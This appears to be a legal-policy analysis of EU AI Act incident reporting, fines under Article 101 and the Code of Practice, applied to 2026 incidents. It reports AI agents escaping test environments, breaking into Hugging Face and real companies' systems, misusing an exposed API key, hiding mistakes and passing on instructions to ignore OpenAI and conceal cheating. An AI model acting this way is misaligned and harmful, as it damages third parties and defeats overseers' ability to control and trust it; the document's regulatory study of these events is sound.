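Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum fine of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that do not answer requests or that refuse access to a model, but Article 101, as amended to 27 July 2026, sets the same maximum for every failure it lists. In each case, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

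| Failure | Can the Commission fine it? | Ground in Article 101(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting a serious incident | Yes | (a), as a breach of Article 55(1)(c) |
| Reporting late | Yes, if the delay was "undue" | (a) |
| Missing a deadline in the Code | Not by itself | None |
| Making a misleading statement in an incident report | Probably | (a) |
| Ignoring a request for information, or giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer | Yes | (b) |
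| Not carrying out a measure requested under Article 93 | Yes | (c) |
| Refusing access for an evaluation | Yes | (d) |

The Commission's power to fine a provider for a misleading incident report is less certain. Ground (b) covers only answers to a request under Article 91, and providers normally file incident reports without waiting for one. The Commission would therefore have to argue that a false report does not contain the "relevant information" that Article 55 requires. It can avoid this problem by formally requesting the same information under Article 91. If the provider repeats the false statement, ground (b) clearly applies.

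Negligence could matter most for incidents that a provider never noticed. A provider with no process for finding incidents can't avoid a fine just by showing that it did not know about one, since its ignorance may result from negligence.

When setting a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments made under a code of practice. The Act does not specify how those commitments should affect the fine. Keeping them should help a signatory, but if a signatory promised to report within five days and then said nothing for two months, the promise might make the failure look worse.

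Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response of no more than 50 pages. The provider can ask to see the Commission's file, which may contain evidence from the victim. Under the implementing regulation, anyone who volunteers documents for such proceedings agrees that the Commission may give the provider access to them. A victim such as Hugging Face would therefore need to mark any business secrets in its logs before handing them over. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

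The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the period starts only when the conduct ends, so it arguably never starts for a provider that never reports an incident. Each request for information, or even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, normally up to a maximum of ten.

### Conduct before 2 August 2026

The duty to report began a year before the Commission could enforce it. The Commission's investigative powers did not fully apply from August 2025, despite widespread reports that they would, according to *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. During the year before enforcement, the Commission planned to rely on alerts from the scientific panel (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). An alert could draw the AI Office's attention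 to a dangerous model, but the Office could not force the provider to answer questions about it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to ask providers about events before that date. Article 91 contains no cut-off date, and what a company did in June may show whether its processes are adequate in October. If a provider gives a misleading answer about an old incident, the Commission can fine it for that answer.

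Fines for the earlier conduct itself are more doubtful. If a provider reported an incident in May 2026 that it should have reported in March, its breach ended before Article 101 applied. The provider could object that EU law does not allow a penalty that was not in force at the time of the breach. The Commission could answer that the legislators had published the fines in 2024, so the provider had fair warning. The provider's objection is probably stronger, because the legislators deliberately delayed Article 101 while letting the duties begin.

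If the provider still had not reported on 2 August, however, its failure continued into the period when fines were available, so the Commission could fine it for at least the part after that date.

The difference matters for the incidents of 2026. If both companies had filed by the end of July, the Commission would find it very hard to punish any lateness in the reports on Hugging Face or on the first three breaches by Anthropic's models. OpenAI could be more exposed over the wiki incident, because it did not confirm that incident publicly until September, but only if the law required a report, which is doubtful.

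### The first requests, August to November 2026

The Commission used its new powers within four weeks. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, but at least some must have gone out earlier.

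According to Mondaq, the larger group of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission asked them for those summaries and for an account of how they comply with copyright law, so these requests had little to do with incidents.

The other group of requests concerned safety and security and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission did not name the developers. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent requests to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some. The Commission may still have been dissatisfied with companies that received no request, and it did not necessarily suspect a breach by those that did.

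On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, according to the European Commission. Virkkunen told the panel that the safety requests covered three topics. The first was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, Constantin reports. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

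These three topics are related to incident reporting. A sealed test environment prevents incidents, outside evaluators may discover them, and monitoring produces the records a provider needs for its report.

Also on 14 October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It said both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had judged them insufficient. Constantin repeats this account but notes that her outlet had not verified it. She adds that Virkkunen did not name the companies in her Dublin speech. Punto Informatico, however, presents the speech as confirming an investigation into both.

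If Euronews is right, the Commission had known about the two companies' incidents since July, but informal contact had still not produced what it wanted by the time it turned to binding requests. The companies were not necessarily hiding anything, since a company that chooses which documents to send may leave out something important because nobody asked for it.

The Commission may request information, evaluate a model and ask for measures without opening the proceedings that can lead to a fine, so the word "investigation" can mislead here. The Commission was still asking questions in November.

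Companies may leave some information out of their answers because they do not think of it as something to disclose. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers present many judgements, such as when to stop testing, as purely technical. She wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which providers make such judgements, and to have them explain what they decided at each one. OpenAI's decision not to stop the test on 27 June seems to be a judgement of this kind, and an incident report that covered only software flaws could easily leave it out.

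The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that fines for model providers may take a while. It opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers, but according to Christoph, none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Fines also carry political risk. After the Commission fined Google in July 2026 under another digital law, Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that researchers and civil society groups had urged the Commission to use its AI powers "with confidence and resolve". A request for information shows resolve with less political risk than a fine, and is probably more useful at this stage.

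### Independent investigation

In a GovAI policy brief of 18 September 2026, Zaheed Kara argues that existing reporting rules do not ensure that anyone independently investigates serious incidents. The public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers. Because reports to the AI Office are confidential, the public would not have seen any that were filed, so this does not prove that the EU's rules failed. Virkkunen's admission that the Commission learned of some cases from the press is stronger evidence that they did.

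The brief recommends that the law require independent investigations of "sufficiently serious incidents and near misses". In the EU, the provider investigates itself and writes the root cause analysis. The Commission can send independent experts to evaluate the model but is not required to.

GovAI's criticism is fair, and the Hugging Face attack supports it. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outsiders in, but it decided which period they would examine. A company that sets the scope of an investigation can exclude its most embarrassing decisions, even unintentionally. An investigator appointed by the Commission could decide how far back to look.

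The usual objections are cost and a shortage of qualified people. Christoph calls the pool of independent evaluators even thinner than the AI Office's own team, and a requirement to investigate every near miss would quickly exhaust it. It would be more realistic to begin with incidents in which someone died or a model broke into another organisation's systems without permission. Even then, letting investigators interview staff would require a change in the law, because Article 92 covers only the evaluation of a model.

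Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, according to Martino Lena. Such teams might have noticed the message board that OpenAI's agents built in May, long before there was an incident to report. But they might also become too close to the people they supervise, so an outside investigation would still be needed when something went wrong.

### Sharing lessons and protecting early candour

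GovAI also wants regulators to ensure that lessons from incidents reach the whole industry. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) explains that one purpose of incident reporting is to prevent past harms from happening again. If only the AI Office reads a report, that report can prevent a repeat at one company at most.

The best evidence for sharing reports with other providers is that Anthropic began searching its old test records only after OpenAI's public announcement. If OpenAI had told only the AI Office, and the Office had not shared the report, Anthropic would probably not have searched when it did.

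There are good reasons not to publish the reports themselves. A first report may contain wrong guesses, details of unfixed flaws, or the name of a victim who wants to stay anonymous. A company that expected its report to be published would have its lawyers remove anything uncertain, but the AI Office needs that information early, when it can still help to stop the damage. Confidentiality therefore makes reports more useful, although it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the company or the regulator.

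The Commission can share lessons from reports without publishing them. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for timely notification of "actionable information to the right sets of actors". In July, the AI Office could have sent every provider of a model with systemic risk a short warning that agents had escaped from a test environment through a package server, and asked them to check their own test environments. Article 78 appears to allow this. The warning could have left out OpenAI's name, though many readers would have guessed it because there are so few companies in the field.

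The AI Office could publish a fuller account of the incident, without trade secrets, once the provider had fixed the problem. The extra work would be modest because the final report must already include the cause. The law does not currently require the AI Office to publish such an account.

The AI Office can use a provider's frank report as the starting point for a fine, and confidentiality does not prevent this. GovAI therefore recommends trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly. Such protection would go well beyond the Code's statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

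A safe harbour could easily protect too much. A provider that knowingly ran dangerous tests in a poorly sealed sandbox, for example, should not escape a fine by reporting the result within five days. But the Commission could promise not to fine a provider for honest mistakes in an early report if it later corrects them, or for reporting an old incident late if it found the incident through its own search. The second promise would be useful because such a search may turn up incidents the provider should have reported months ago, and under the present rules its lawyers could reasonably advise it not to look.

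## What the signatories promised and what they have done

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code of Practice, and xAI has signed only its Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Apart from Meta, every company whose models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 had signed, so the year is a reasonable test of whether signatories do what they promised.

### Who signed and who refused

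In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. The best known were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others were Aleph Alpha, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Dweve, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The list was slightly longer on 1 August 2025, with about 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

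For many of these companies, the promise to report serious incidents has little practical effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that neither develops nor intends to develop a model with systemic risk may sign the safety chapter, but Article 55 does not apply to it. The Commission's list does not show which signatories have such a model. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI do, since CSET named a model from each as above the compute threshold in 2025.

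xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and its copyright rules an overreach. It must therefore show in some other way that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. On serious incidents, it has made the same promise as OpenAI or Google, because Commitment 9 is in the chapter it signed.

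Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced the same month that Meta would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. On incident reporting, Commitment 9 does go further than Article 55, because it covers cybersecurity breaches and a model's entire development. But it reduces legal uncertainty by setting deadlines in days, so companies that follow the Code don't have to guess what the Act means by "undue delay".

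Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration also objected and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. He expected signatories to face less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines. Meta could still sign, because there is no deadline. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not among the signatories either.

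The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a natural place to settle whether an event like the one on DseWiki counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, because all the companies with an interest in the answer except Meta already meet there.

### What companies had published by November 2025

Three months after the duty began to apply, the Future of Life Institute searched public documents and companies' survey answers for evidence that large AI companies had a framework for reporting serious incidents. It recorded "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

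This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Commitment 9 requires a signatory to have a reporting process but not to publish a description of it. OpenAI told the institute in the survey that it had formal incident response plans, with thresholds for escalating a problem and staff on call. It added that it could withdraw a model worldwide at short notice, and had done so after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. These measures are for responding to an incident. The institute was looking for how a company reports one to the authorities, and a company can respond very well without having any plan for reporting.

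Two of the five companies had promised to share information with a government under certain conditions. Anthropic said it would notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, one of the company's own safety standards. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with "appropriate government authorities" if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both promises depend on a model's capabilities, whereas the Code's reporting duty applies after a serious incident. If a less capable model contributed to someone's death, neither promise would apply, but its provider would have ten days to report the death under the Code.

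The institute also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published reports on how criminals and state-backed groups misuse their models. These reports are useful to researchers, but each company chooses which cases to include and when to publish, so a regulator could not rely on them to learn of an attack within five days.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The institute could not tell how they use the agreement in practice, and saw no public sign that xAI shares information about incidents with other companies. The agreement does not replace reporting to the AI Office, but it could have helped in the summer of 2026, when four of its members turned out to have had the same problem with the same supplier.

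The most detailed public answer came from Z.ai, a Chinese developer that has not signed the Code. It told the institute that it had a documented emergency plan with a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies. It also claimed to have held at least one full emergency drill in the past year.

The institute's comparison did not cover Microsoft, Amazon or Mistral. A company that wants to write a framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows what the document might look like for an imaginary developer. The example draws mainly on the Code, but METR warns that it may not be fully compliant.

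### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI has since published two frameworks. The first, announced on 28 May 2026, explains how its practices match new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The second, from September, is for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models. The table compares them on four questions that matter for incident reporting.

| Question | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Misalignment reporting framework, September 2026 |
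|---|---|---|
| Is there a named process? | Yes, an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, alongside a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents | Yes, a process for investigating and disclosing misalignment |
| Who decides? | Response teams investigate. Nobody is named as deciding whether to report | Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate |
| Who receives the report, and when? | "Appropriate authorities", within "the required deadlines". It names neither the AI Office nor the Code's time limits | The public, sometimes before OpenAI has fixed the problem |
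| Who can raise a case? | Staff, users, regulators and the press | Employees can flag cases |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of OpenAI's models with systemic risk in the EU. That company is responsible for complying with the Code, under the oversight of its own board, so the Commission knows which company to ask if a report is late. But the people who first learn of an incident may well work for the American company. The document does not explain how quickly they must tell the Irish company, and a five-day reporting deadline leaves little time to pass the information on.

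The missing deadlines are a smaller problem than they seem, because the published document only summarizes the Safety and Security Framework. The AI Office can read the full version, which may well include them. Still, OpenAI could easily publish the deadlines, and they are the part a new employee is most likely to get wrong.

The order of OpenAI's steps is more worrying, because it suggests a single report after the repair. OpenAI writes that once it has decided an incident is reportable, it will gather information "from the investigation and remediation phase" for the authorities. Under the Code, the first report on a cyberattack is due within five days, when the company may not yet know how the agents got in. OpenAI's reference to required deadlines should take priority if the two conflict, but staff who follow the steps in order could easily start writing too late.

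OpenAI also distinguishes between its legal reporting obligations and cases in which outside contact is "advisable", and puts voluntary commitments in the second group. Because signing the Code is voluntary, that group could include reports on cybersecurity breaches that the Act does not cover. "Advisable" is too weak a description of these reports, because signatories have promised to send them.

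The framework's definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Sorting incidents by that standard would miss nearly everything on the EU's list, which starts with the death of one person. OpenAI says its response plan has a broad scope and uses definitions suited to operational decisions, so it probably doesn't sort incidents this way.

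A final weakness is that OpenAI's framework may not cover models the company is still testing. It covers external deployments, and some internal deployments where the risk is that a model gets around the company's oversight. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did get around that oversight, but OpenAI could say that it was testing the research model behind most of the attack and had not deployed it. The Code's promise to report incidents applies throughout a model's lifecycle, whether or not the model has been deployed, and OpenAI should bring its framework into line with it.

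OpenAI published the framework within about two days of an internal team seeing agents use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet. Under the framework, a report from an employee should lead to an assessment of whether the event is a safety incident and how severe it is. OpenAI has not said whether anyone made that assessment in May. Because there is one plan for AI safety and another for cybersecurity, each team may have assumed that the other would handle the problem.

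OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) on 31 July, ten days after admitting that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The post cites the framework as a way to turn principles into practical decisions, including decisions about incident response. It also presents cybersecurity as an example of good governance, in a section that does not mention the attack.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

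After researchers revealed what OpenAI's agents had done on DseWiki, OpenAI said that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing unexpected behaviour by its systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company saw no clear standard for reporting misalignment, its own or anyone else's. According to the article, OpenAI had signed one, the Code, though a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit the Code's categories cleanly.

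The Code sets a standard for reporting harm but not for reporting strange behaviour that has so far hurt nobody, so a company that wants to disclose such behaviour has to make its own rules.

OpenAI published those rules on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six cases. An image on the page labels the framework voluntary. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. OpenAI is also working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government; the EU already has a channel for such reports, which OpenAI has used.

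The six cases are mostly small. Some models hid mistakes from users, and others uploaded files to the internet to cite them as sources. In one case, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI and conceal cheating. None of these is obviously a serious incident. The closest is the case of a model that used an exposed API key, a kind of password for software, without authorisation while answering a question about earnings in a Californian county. A single use of the key for a routine question would hardly count as a serious cybersecurity breach.

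The Code covers these events only if a serious incident has already happened, so the framework partly fills the gap for near misses. It also commits OpenAI to publishing a case before it has fully mitigated the problem, which goes further than the confidential reports the Code requires.

OpenAI had been slow to disclose these cases. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered each one. It found one on 9 August, 38 days before publication, another on 9 July, 69 days before, and at least three on 25 May, 114 days before. One upload dates from October 2025. The Code's longest deadline for a first report is fifteen days. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI was not required to report most of these cases, but outsiders can't judge whether a framework meant to speed up disclosure works unless it has deadlines of some kind.

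In May, OpenAI discovered the misuse of the API key and an unauthorised upload within a day or so of the sighting of agents on the message board. Any one of these events could pass for an oddity, but together they suggested that models were finding unapproved ways to act on the internet. An incident process that compared cases might have revealed this pattern.

OpenAI decides what to publish under the framework, and it says that the first six reports do not cover every case it knows about or show how often misalignment happens. The framework also cannot replace a report to the AI Office. If OpenAI's safety leaders decide that an event is merely misalignment, someone still has to check whether it led to one of the harms on the EU's list.

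### The intrusions by Google's and Meta's models

On 18 September 2026, Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had broken into the systems of three companies in May. The intrusions happened during cybersecurity tests run by Irregular, the Israeli start-up that also ran the tests in which Anthropic's models breached outside organisations.

Irregular had asked Gemini to extract data from fictional companies in an environment that should have been offline. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, which relays a report in the Guardian, says that someone had switched on the internet connection by mistake. In one of the three tests, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Gemini guessed the password to the real company's service. In the other two, it found and used login details that real companies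 had left in public code repositories. Google says that the model stopped each time after it identified the company as real.

Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular says the breaches disclosed by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all part of the same issue, and that it told the developers in late July. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, in which test systems were left online while the models were told they were in a simulation. Meta's model hacked a third-party service. These breaches were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own test environment.

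Constantin concludes that this is mainly a problem of managing a supplier, and much less one of four companies losing control of four models. That conclusion usefully corrects the more alarming coverage, but a shared supplier also makes early reporting more valuable. A company that finds a faulty test environment can fix its own contract with the supplier, while a regulator that receives four reports naming the same supplier in one week can warn everyone else who uses it. Irregular had no duty to report under Article 55, because it is not the provider of the models it tests, so the AI Office depended on Irregular's customers to report.

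Google gave several reasons for not announcing the intrusions. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that Google thought its safety measures had worked because the model stopped. Google also told the Guardian that the companies had suffered no damage. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google does not regard the incidents as misalignment. Google made sure the three companies knew about the intrusions.

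Those are decent reasons for not issuing a press release, which neither the Act nor the Code requires, but less convincing ones for not telling the AI Office. Misalignment is not a criterion for reporting in either text, and under the Code a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if nothing else goes wrong. Gemini did stop, which is relevant to how serious the breach was, but only after it had logged in to three companies' systems.

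Under the Act alone, Google probably did not have to report, because unauthorised access is not on the list of harms and Google says it caused no damage. It might have had to if the model saw personal data and somebody had broken data protection law. Under the Code, the duty to report depends on whether three short intrusions add up to a "serious" breach. Google could reasonably argue that Anthropic's decision to inform the Commission does not set a standard for milder cases, because the Claude models did worse, and one of them uploaded a malicious package to a public registry. Even so, a signatory would have been wise to report if it learned in late July 2026 that its model had entered three real companies' systems, when the Commission was already asking two competitors about similar events.

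If the breach was serious, Google had five days to report it. The company detected the incidents in July, so the deadline was 5 August at the latest, more than six weeks before it confirmed them to the press.

No public source appears to show whether Google or Meta told the AI Office about their incidents. On 31 July, Commission officials said "the two providers", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, had informed them, The Indian Express reported. Google might have filed a report a few days later. Virkkunen mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta on 9 October, but they were already public by then, so her remark doesn't show that the companies had reported them. The Commission's formal questions to developers in August covered outside evaluations of models, according to Mondaq, so it has had an opportunity to ask about the incidents.

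### Which incidents the AI Office heard about

| Incident | Company | Did the company report it to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Yes |
| Three breaches disclosed in July | Anthropic | Yes, according to Virkkunen |
| Fourth breach, found in August | Anthropic | Not publicly known |
| Messages on DseWiki | OpenAI | Disputed |
| Activity on RubyGems | OpenAI | No formal report by 18 September |
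| Intrusions in Irregular's tests | OpenAI | Not publicly known |
| Three intrusions by Gemini | Google | Not publicly known |
| Intrusion in Irregular's tests | Meta | Not publicly known |

The two confirmed reports concern the incidents that were hardest to keep quiet. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI contacted the Commission, and Anthropic was about to publish its own findings. Confidential reports on the other incidents may exist, so these two cases do not show that companies report only what is about to become public. But the record contains no evidence that a signatory has ever told the AI Office about an incident it did not expect the public to hear of. The EU needs a legal reporting duty for incidents that companies do not expect to become public.

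### Whether OpenAI reads the duty narrowly

Euractiv inferred that OpenAI interprets the reporting duty narrowly, because the company had reported the attack on Hugging Face but, according to Euractiv, not the episodes on DseWiki and RubyGems.

Another explanation is that, in the other incidents, OpenAI saw no harm of the kind the law lists. Under either explanation, OpenAI would report the Hugging Face incident and none of the others. The explanations differ on moderate harms, such as one user's stay in hospital. A company that reads the duty narrowly would not report such a harm, because it reserves reports for disasters, while a company that looks for any listed harm would report it.

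OpenAI's account supports the second explanation. According to CNA, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the activity on the wiki because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already made public. By contrast, OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack under its usual playbook for security incidents. However, OpenAI was explaining why it had not told the public, not how it had dealt with the AI Office, so this is only indirect evidence of how it reads Article 55.

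Euractiv's inference also depends on its disputed claim that OpenAI did not report the wiki. If OpenAI did report it, the company told the regulator about an event that probably caused none of the listed harms, which reflects a broad reading. Hennis argues that OpenAI filed a report that the Act may not have required.

RubyGems does not help Euractiv much either, since a company could read the duty generously and still not report a near miss.

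The second explanation is more likely on the present evidence, but it is not entirely reassuring. OpenAI seems to have asked whether the event on the wiki was a security incident, rather than whether it led to a harm on the list. That test works for hacking but would fail for a chatbot that contributed to a user's psychological illness, where no system is breached and no security team gets an alert. OpenAI's framework says the company checks every safety incident against the legal criteria for reporting, and this check matters most in cases that look like research findings.

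The AI Office may have better evidence. OpenAI's models gained access to outside systems in Irregular's tests, and the company's agents took over one of its own servers on 5 July. Both are moderate cases under the Code. If OpenAI reported them, Euractiv's theory is wrong, but if it reported neither, the theory is much more plausible, at least for the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches.

Euractiv also reported that the Commission was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models. This suggests that the AI Office is concerned with more than whether providers file incident reports.

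### What Meta owes without having signed

Meta has the same duty under Article 55(1)(c) as every other provider of a model with systemic risk, but it has avoided the additional promises in Commitment 9. The table compares Meta's position with Google's, assuming in each case that the company's model contributed to the event and that the Act covers the model.

| Event | Google, under the Code | Meta, under the Act alone |
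|---|---|---|
| Irreversible disruption of a power grid | Report within 2 days | Report without undue delay |
| A user's death | Report within 10 days | Report without undue delay |
| Serious cybersecurity breach with no other listed harm | Report within 5 days | Probably no report |
| Near miss with no related serious incident | No separate report | No report |

Meta's greater freedom in the first two rows is mostly theoretical, because the Commission is likely to measure any delay against the Code's deadlines. If Meta took three weeks to report a death, it would need a reason specific to the case, such as difficulty getting evidence from a company running its own copy of the model.

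The third row describes the intrusion in Irregular's tests. If the only harm was unauthorised access, Meta could lawfully have kept it from the AI Office, while Google, whose model did something similar in the same series of tests, had at least an arguable duty to report under the Code. Oddly, Meta has less to report because it declined to sign, and the signatories can be criticised for breaking a rule that does not bind their competitor. Some of them may wonder what they gained. The usual answer is trust and a simpler way to prove compliance, but this will satisfy them only if the Commission visibly treats non-signatories with more suspicion.

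The Commission can ask Meta exactly how it demonstrates compliance "through other means". In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public answer on incident reporting for Meta or for the signatories it examined.

The model's release date could also matter. Meta has said that it used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, well above the threshold for systemic risk. Meta released that model in 2024, so the company has until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act. A new model placed on the EU market in 2026 gets no grace period. Meta's obligations over the intrusion in Irregular's tests therefore depend on which model was involved, whether Meta had released it, and whether anyone suffered one of the listed harms. The AI Office can require Meta to answer all three questions even though Meta never signed the Code.
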